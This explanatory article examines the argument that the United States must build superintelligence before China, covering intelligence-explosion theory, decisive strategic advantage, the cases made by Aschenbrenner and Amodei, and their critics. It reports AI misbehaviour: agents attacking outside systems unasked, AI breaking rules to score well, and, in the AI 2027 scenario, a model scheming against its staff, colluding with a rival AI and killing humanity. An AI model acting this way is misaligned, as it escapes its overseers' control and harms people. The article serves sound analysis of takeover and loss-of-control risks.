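# The intelligence explosion and the US–China AI race: the argument, its premises and its critics

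## The argument and the terms it uses

Since about 2024 a number of AI researchers, company executives and government advisers have argued that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. The argument joins two ideas. One comes from early computing: a machine able to design better machines could set off a rapid run of improvement. The other is about states: the country where this happens first will dominate the rest, and go on dominating them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an influential version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In full, the argument has eight steps:

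1. AI will take over the work of AI research.
2. Progress in AI will then accelerate sharply.
3. During that acceleration, a small lead in time will become a large gap in capability.
4. The leading country will be able to convert that gap into military and political dominance.
5. The dominance will last.
6. China is trying to get there first, or soon will be.
7. The winner will control what it builds.
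8. So the United States should race.

Advocates rarely state the argument in full. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz observes that people usually debate the conclusion rather than the premises, although each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

Steps 1 to 3 are forecasts about technology, and laboratories can produce evidence on them by measuring how much research AI already does and whether this speeds up progress. Step 7 is also mostly a technical forecast, since it depends on whether engineers can make a superintelligent system do what its owners want, but it raises the political question of who would control the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever controls such a system could use it to overthrow their own government. American voters could therefore lose their say in government even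 if the United States won the race.

Steps 4 to 6 are claims about how much a technical edge helps a state in war and diplomacy, whether its rivals could resist or catch up, and what China's leaders want.

Step 8 is a recommendation, so it depends on a value judgement as well as forecasts. The judgement is that American dominance would be good, or at least better than Chinese dominance. Mateusz calls this the "beneficial US hegemony thesis" and separates it from the claim that racing is the best available way to secure American values, even after accounting for how rivals react. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a race could leave the United States ahead of China but worse off than if neither country had raced.

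Advocates don't need to be certain of any step. Amadori and colleagues note that advocates tend to present winning as something the United States must attempt, and that few confidently predict success. If permanent domination by a rival is bad enough, a modest chance of it might justify a large effort. But the same reasoning also counts against their case, because a modest chance that nobody can control the winning system matters a great deal too.

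Critics reject different steps of the argument. Those who think racing is self-defeating often accept the forecasts of rapid progress but deny that the winner would stay in control (step 7). Others deny that China is trying to reach superintelligence first (step 6), and some of them add that American racing could prompt it to try. People who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy doubt that progress will jump, or that any lead will turn into lasting dominance (steps 2 to 5).

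### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A program that could do the work of most lawyers, accountants and programmers would be AGI, but one that can only play chess would not, even if it beats every grandmaster. Usage varies a good deal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the editors let each contributor define both "AGI" and "race".

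Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. For example, a superintelligent system could take a problem that a good research institute had worked on for years, in any field, and solve it in an afternoon.

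The supposed route from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the more capable successor might then find a larger saving for the model after it. An intelligence explosion occurs if this loop makes AI progress much faster than before, over months or a few years. Five years of ordinary progress in six months would count.

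The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. He gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything else.

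Good attached a condition to that last claim: the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit the condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes it and disputes it, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. People have therefore disagreed about step 7 for about as long as the argument has existed.

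Good's reasoning covers only the first two steps, and he did not conclude that they would lead to a race. In the 1962 essay he thought it desirable to eventually have a single machine, controlled by the United Nations. He guessed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He put the date at 1978.

His word "unquestionably" now looks too strong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on the returns to reinvested thinking, meaning how much a system's intelligence grows when it is used to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if *k* is below one. Enrico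 Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006, which was enough to double its output every two minutes.

Yudkowsky describes three corresponding cases for AI. If each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, self-improvement soon levels off, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". If returns are slightly better than break-even, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the economy's thinking. An explosion happens only if returns are high and come quickly. Yudkowsky explicitly offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence. It does show that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because AI could do all AI research and still face problems that get harder faster than the AI gets better.

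### Decisive strategic advantage

The link from an intelligence explosion to world power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable" a single AI project "to achieve complete world domination". He argues that whether any project gains one depends heavily on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time. For periods in between, either outcome is possible.

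Bostrom illustrates the acceleration with a simple equation, in which *I* is the AI system's capability and *c* is the research effort that people supply. He assumes that further gains get easier in proportion to the system's current capability. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at the rate *c* × *I*, and Bostrom sets it to double every 18 months. Once the AI adds its own effort, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. He measures time from the point when the AI contributes as much as people do. In the equation, capability next doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite at month 18, so the assumptions must fail before then.

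Two projects six months apart on that curve illustrate step 3. If capability doubled steadily every 18 months, the leader would always be about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. Past the crossover, the ratio grows even though the lead stays at six months. It reaches about 2.3 when the leader is twelve months past the crossover, and about 8 at seventeen months.

The result depends on the assumption that gains keep getting easier. Bostrom also works through a case in which the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the research itself. Growth is then exponential, and the ratio between two projects on the same path never grows, though it could be large from the start if growth is very fast. Step 3 in its strong form therefore requires progress whose growth rate keeps rising, not just fast progress. Bostrom says that nobody has yet established how the difficulty changes in the relevant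 range.

In a simpler example, Bostrom supposes that the transition takes a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and that the leading project starts six months ahead. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would be enough for the leader to disable competing projects and make its position permanent.

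A six-month lead is plausible by historical standards. Bostrom estimates that the second superpower trailed the first by between one and 60 months on six strategic Cold War technologies, including the fission bomb and the first satellite. Followers usually gain from imitation and espionage, but Bostrom worries that a follower who falls too far behind loses this advantage because the leader's methods have become too advanced to copy.

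His example of something close to a decisive advantage is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. In theory the United States could have used it to threaten or destroy any rival nuclear programme, or to bargain for a world government that alone held the bomb. It did neither, which shows that a state can hold such an advantage without using it. It is also unclear whether the United States had one. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on the book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it.

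Bostrom writes about projects, which could belong to a company, a state or a group of states, whereas the modern race argument is about countries. He expects governments to nationalise any project on their soil that seems close to success, provided that they see it coming. If the US government does not nationalise an American company's project, that company's lead is not automatically a lead for the United States.

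### The security dilemma

States can end up racing even if none of them wants to dominate anyone. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, which makes another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. In the 1980s, for example, Ronald Reagan wanted a shield against nuclear attack. Soviet leaders saw it as a threat, since a country with a working shield could strike without fear of retaliation. Reagan offered to share the technology at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, but Bostrom recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse and remarked that the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

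Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence could produce an intense dilemma of this kind, because the prize might be control of the world. In one of the papers collected by RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a disarming advantage might attack first.

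The dilemma also complicates the logic of the chain. If Chinese leaders respond to what they see in Washington, their intentions (step 6) depend partly on whether the United States has already acted on step 8, so American planners cannot treat those intentions as fixed.

### Race and competition

In the sense the argument requires, a race to superintelligence means that two or more countries are each trying to build superintelligence first. Much of what people call "the AI race" is competition over other things. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology on which other countries build.

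Speakers often switch between these senses without saying so. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which is the narrow sense or close to it. A year later David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, an example given in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. His reasoning suits a contest for market share, where the United States wants other countries to build on American hardware. In a race to superintelligence, the same sale would send abroad chips that the front-runner badly needs. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) likewise writes of a "race for global adoption", to be won on price and quantity as well as performance.

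Lawfare has published an objection to the race metaphor, arguing that the space race had an endpoint, a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. Advocates of the eight-step argument would disagree, because they think the race ends when one country's lead becomes decisive. That endpoint depends entirely on steps 2 to 5. Without them, the countries would still compete over chips, customers and weapons, perhaps fiercely, but the one in second place would keep its industry and its army and could try again later.

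Chinese leaders often say that they want their country to lead in AI, and they fund that goal. Mateusz points out that wanting to lead an industry and benefit from it economically and militarily is different from seeking world domination through a single technology. Subsidies for chip factories show that China is competing, but supporting step 6 requires evidence that its government is trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

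## The case for reaching superintelligence before China

Aschenbrenner's essay, published in June 2024, follows nearly all eight steps of the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has set out a second version in essays published since October 2024. Both expect AI to speed up its own development and think that a country a few years behind would be close to helpless. They disagree about what is holding China back, and Amodei says more about allies and limits on the winner.

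### From automated research to military superiority

Aschenbrenner began with two trends: developers were using more computing power for leading models, and better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result. The abstract of a talk he gave, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), puts each trend at about half an order of magnitude a year. This means that computing power roughly tripled each year, while the amount needed for a given result fell to about a third. Based on these trends, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

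AI would then have to take over only one occupation, AI research, for progress to jump. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a digest of the essay, Aschenbrenner expected there to be enough computers within a few years to run 100 million AI researchers, each as good as a human. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* adds that each might work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicted that this workforce could do ten years' work on algorithms in one year. At half an order of magnitude per year of work, ten years' work would make AI training about 100,000 times more efficient.

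The forecast might still come true even if most of the copies sat idle for lack of computers to run their experiments. A leading laboratory in 2024 had a few thousand researchers at most, so 100 million copies would be more than ten thousand times as many, yet he assumed only a tenfold gain in speed.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many soldiers, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth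 aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China does, so the Gulf War supports only part of his claim. For the rest, he relies on forecasts that better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

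### The arithmetic of a lead

If AI makes research ten times faster, and one country reaches this point six months before its rival, then in those six months it will do research that would have taken five years at the old pace.

The lead takes time to grow. On the day the leader speeds up tenfold, it is still only six months' worth of research ahead. Each month after that, the leader does ten months' worth and the follower does one, so the gap widens by nine. It reaches 33 months' worth after three months and 60 after six. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, the gap stays at five years' worth.

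In general, the final gap is the lead multiplied by the speed-up:

| Lead when research speeds up | Gap at 3 times the old speed | Gap at 10 times | Gap at 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 20 months | about 8 years |
| 6 months | 18 months | 5 years | 25 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 100 years |

At a tenfold speed-up, the United States would need to be two or three years ahead to have the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq, which fits Aschenbrenner's main claim. He also thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. With a six-month lead, research would have to run 40 to 60 times faster to open the same gap of 20 to 30 years. Otherwise the leader would need a weapon that does not depend on decades of accumulated technology, and Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces.

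Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If the United States still had that whole lead when research sped up tenfold, the lead would be worth 10 to 20 years of research at the earlier pace.

The calculation assumes that the follower gets no benefit from the leader's AI. But the follower might rent the leader's models, copy its published methods or steal its software, any of which would narrow the gap. The calculation also measures research, not production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, which would extend the tenfold rate well beyond AI. But armies can't use a new missile design until factories have built the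 missiles. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will take over factory work too, and that the leader's economy might then grow by tens of percent a year.

### How China could compete

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that once Chinese leaders take AGI seriously, they will make an extraordinary effort that could succeed. He thought China's best models were about level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He did not claim that China was already racing to superintelligence, and he wrote that he did not know the Communist Party's intentions.

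Aschenbrenner expected China to build more than the United States and to steal what it could not invent. Chinese firms could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though these cost two to three times as much as current Nvidia chips for the same performance. He thought China could afford this, because manufacturing chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest computer clusters, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

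American algorithms would be harder for China to match. Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years they might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he considered security at American laboratories so poor that China could steal them, and he believed that someone could explain the essential ideas in a one-hour call. A thief could also copy the finished model and use it to start an intelligence explosion. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quotes his forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to the Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. It is hard to tell whether the forecast came true, since neither China nor the laboratories would have much reason to announce a theft.

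### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner does not assume that the winner will control what it builds (step 7). He expects severe problems in making superhuman systems trustworthy, and he thinks the United States might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or give a large share of its computing power to safety research.

Aschenbrenner regards a long lead as a safety measure in itself, because the leader can "cash in" part of it when something looks dangerous. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end the same pause four months behind. At a tenfold speed-up, four months means more than three years' worth of research. He expects a government with such a short lead to abandon caution and race.

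By the same arithmetic, each month of the pause in the example gives up ten months' worth of research relative to the rival. A government that accepts step 4 will see this as a large sacrifice of military power. A government with a long lead could pause and stay ahead, but it would still have to choose the pause over more power, and Aschenbrenner offers no mechanism that would make it do so.

Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a US–China treaty on AI fanciful. By the time both governments are worried enough to want one, he argues, they will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good, so each will be tempted to resume development in secret. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating and rushing to build a few more. He would rather negotiate after the United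 States has clearly won the race. Under the deal he proposes, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons.

### Amodei and the coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep adversaries from getting chips. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until even hostile governments found it better to accept its terms.

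Chips became central to Amodei's case in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to American ones at a low reported cost, and many commentators concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier. But in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he argued that the export limits had not failed. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips. If China could get that many, two powers would have such AI. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

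Anthropic has made the same argument to Congress. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on the company's position, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Aschenbrenner also supported export controls, but he expected China to manage with chips it made itself and thought weak laboratory security was the more urgent problem. If he is right about the chips, export controls will delay China less than Amodei hopes. Amodei's view implies that stolen algorithms would be of limited use to China without the hardware to run them at scale.

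In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returned to his image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the central thought experiment, quoted in TheZvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten mental steps for every one the rest of humanity takes. One of his fears is that a dictator would own this country of geniuses. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He also argued that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI even if every company in the democracies stopped.

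The same month, the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported by Bloomberg (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Someone can agree with him about chips without accepting the rest of the case. TheZvi, for example, supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes.

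Amodei made his boldest military claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that a country with 100 million AI geniuses could put ten million each to work on strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research, and that a nation three years behind might face it as medieval swordsmen would face US Marines of the Second World War. This comparison implies a far larger gap than the arithmetic above. At a tenfold speed-up, a three-year lead is worth thirty years, which is the technological gap in the Gulf War. Roughly five centuries separate the swordsmen from the Marines, so research would have to run well over a hundred times faster for a three-year lead to be worth that much.

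By September 2026 Amodei was calling for deliberate limits on how fast AI capabilities advance, but he kept his premise about China (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) quotes his view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. This condition turns Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a lead into a limit on how much they can slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If the American lead is one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a delay that long would use up most or all of it.

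In his essay on slowing down AI, Amodei also asks Washington to tighten limits on chip exports, because a longer US lead would permit a longer slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need for cooperation with China while trying to widen the US lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives the company a commercial reason to want them held back.

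Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. Amodei's wording partly answers this objection. He says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that if they kept control they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A Chinese victory would be dangerous in either case, but an American victory is better only if American companies are less likely to lose control. Amodei says that they are "carefully preventing" these risks, but his evidence is weak. He wrote the same essay partly in response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and he reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

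### The argument in Washington

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI the first recommendation in its November 2024 report to Congress. The executive branch would get authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies the highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. The commission defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition closer to what others call superintelligence.

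The day after Amodei published his September essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He did not say what winning would mean, though he suggested that winning would help in dealing with the technology's risks. Amodei, by contrast, treats the American lead as time in which to slow down.

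In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). The September claim would be true if a lead brought permanent dominance, but an exaggeration if it brought only larger exports and better drones.

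### Why an authoritarian victory would be worse

The case for racing also needs a moral premise, that domination by an authoritarian state would be far worse than domination by a democratic one. Anthropic has given a mild version, that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence might make a dictatorship permanent, which none has ever been. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Robots that obey one person would do neither, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of dissent.

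Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a system that lets people disagree, experiment and correct mistakes. His argument, he says, does not depend on American values being the right ones. This makes it a better argument than an appeal to patriotism, since someone who dislikes most of what the United States does abroad could accept it.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends partly on how bad an authoritarian victory would be. As an invented example, suppose that racing makes an authoritarian victory 20 percentage points less likely, but makes it five points more likely that nobody can control the winning system. Count loss of control as a loss of 100 and a democratic victory as zero. If an authoritarian victory counts as a loss of 50, racing removes 10 from the expected loss and adds 5. If it counts as a loss of 10, racing removes only 2 and still adds 5.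 Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to race.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The objection shows that repression at home is weak evidence of aggression abroad, so advocates need other evidence, such as Beijing's threats against Taiwan, which Aschenbrenner cites. Aschenbrenner allows that the Communist Party might leave other countries alone, but he does not want their freedom to depend on its restraint. The objection also does not refute his point about permanence, because unending repression of more than a billion people would be a catastrophe even if it stopped at China's borders.

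### Dominance by any one state

Aschenbrenner's reasoning about permanence applies to every government, since robot soldiers would be no more likely to mutiny against an American president than against a Chinese general secretary. He admits that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition of tolerating rival values will hold.

Amodei has given the problem more attention. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda absolutely. He worries about autonomous weapons mainly because they leave too few "fingers on the button", since a leader would no longer need thousands of soldiers to cooperate. Axios adds that he counts AI companies, including by implication his own, among those who might abuse the technology.

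His June 2026 essay proposes checks at home and abroad. Courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, and judges might hold an off switch. The government could not use such weapons against Americans, or get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the state would have a right to AI advice as capable as the state's own. Abroad, the coalition would consist of sovereign countries and would admit any state that met its standards, ideally the whole world.

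Most of these checks are still proposals, and they would have to be in force before the dangerous systems arrive. Amodei opens the same essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. The allies in the coalition have some leverage over the United States today because Taiwan makes America's most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. But if one country's superintelligence could overcome every rival, it could overcome the allies too. China also could not enforce the promise of non-interference that Aschenbrenner wants the winner to make.

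Advocates can reply that somebody will hold this power whatever the United States does, and that an elected government with independent courts is the least bad candidate. This reply is strong if no agreement could keep every country from building such a system, and much of the case therefore depends on Aschenbrenner's few paragraphs arguing that a treaty would fail.

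## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics accept almost everything advocates of racing say about superintelligence but still think the United States should not race to build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt, without defending, the advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, they argue, a racing state runs a serious risk of provoking a war, losing control of its AI and destroying its own democracy.

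Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also warn of war and loss of control, but they start with the simpler danger that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and by the advocates' own account the runner-up would be at the winner's mercy. Katzke and Futerman add that a crash programme could help the runner-up if spies stole its results, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project. Tighter security would help, but cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely would be expensive and might put off the best researchers. Such security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, which a rival could destroy in a single attack.

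### Provoking a war

The United States might well win an all-out war with China, but it would not risk losing a major city to a nuclear strike to do so, and this protects China. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, which is disputed, that protection would end when the American project to build it succeeded. A rival that wanted to stop the project would have to attack before then.

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might stop short of an all-out nuclear strike and instead attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, betting that the war would stay limited. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They also note that Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when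 the Soviet Union collapsed. A Russian or Chinese planner could reasonably read that as a threat.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without risking such an attack:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race against it.
- The United States might hide its progress. But foreign intelligence services can watch construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
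- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare lead to spend on safety.

Their answer to the first is too quick. An advocate could say that China is bound to realise eventually, and that the United States should finish before it does. But anyone who believes this should want the project kept quiet, and so should not call for a new Manhattan Project in a public report to Congress.

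Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China bombing a nuclear-armed country to stop its companies from training software. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

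War could also start without anyone planning a preventive strike. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might let a machine decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Measuring a rival's AI is also much harder than counting its missiles, so two countries might both go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know, for example, that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, making a crisis there more likely to end in war.

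### Losing control of the AI

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is that people would lose control of a superintelligent system. They argue that the risk, whatever its size, is higher if the advocates are right about military advantage. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. And for one country to get that far ahead, its AI would probably have to improve very fast, since rivals could see a slow advance coming and copy it or interfere. That speed would also make the AI harder to control, because methods that worked on last month's system may not work on one that is many times more capable, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones.

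Competition gives developers a further reason to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study this. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

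Suppose that two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 know each other's strength, and that enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will accept any odds of success above zero. To be sure of winning, the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.3, at which point the weaker team could match it only by dropping every precaution. The stronger team then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the weaker team would be less willing to risk disaster, and the stronger team could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win.

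In this version of the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead allows more safety. It also means that close races are the most dangerous, and nobody can be sure beforehand that a race won't be close.

Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that more information usually increases the risk of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, they choose complete safety, so there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If every team knows every team's capability,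 the risk rises to five in twelve, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, however, public capabilities can be safer than private ones. With *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private, though it is only 50% if no team knows any capabilities, even its own. More teams can also increase the risk. In the example where two ignorant teams ran no risk, five would run a 60% risk. This is relevant to the US–China race because each country has several competing companies.

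Teams in the model can't agree to stop, so it covers only what they know about each other's strength. It therefore doesn't show that the United States and China should avoid inspecting each other's AI projects. A government that learns its rival is one month behind may cut corners, but it may relax if it learns that the rival has shut down its largest training runs.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, illustrates these pressures. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI model to help build the next, and China steals one of them. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain has a model that does AI research better than any human, and its staff find signs that the model is working against them. With the Chinese project about two months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether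 to keep using the model.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because it is afraid of losing to China. The model designs a successor that is loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, replaces the model with one that people can understand, and keeps control, though this leaves a handful of people with enormous power. The story shows how reasonable each step towards disaster could look to people who think they have only a two-month lead, but it is not evidence that either ending is likely.

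The group behind the scenario has since pushed back its dates. Kokotajlo's own central estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and in November 2025 he put it at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The later date would give governments more time to reach an agreement, but it would not make the committee's choice any easier. In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among the calls for international limits on developing superintelligence.

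Rendall and colleagues see early signs of the control problem in existing systems. They cite investigations of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI will knowingly break rules to score well. They also doubt that the United States would use a lead to fix such problems, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what people want.

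### Who would control the winner's AI

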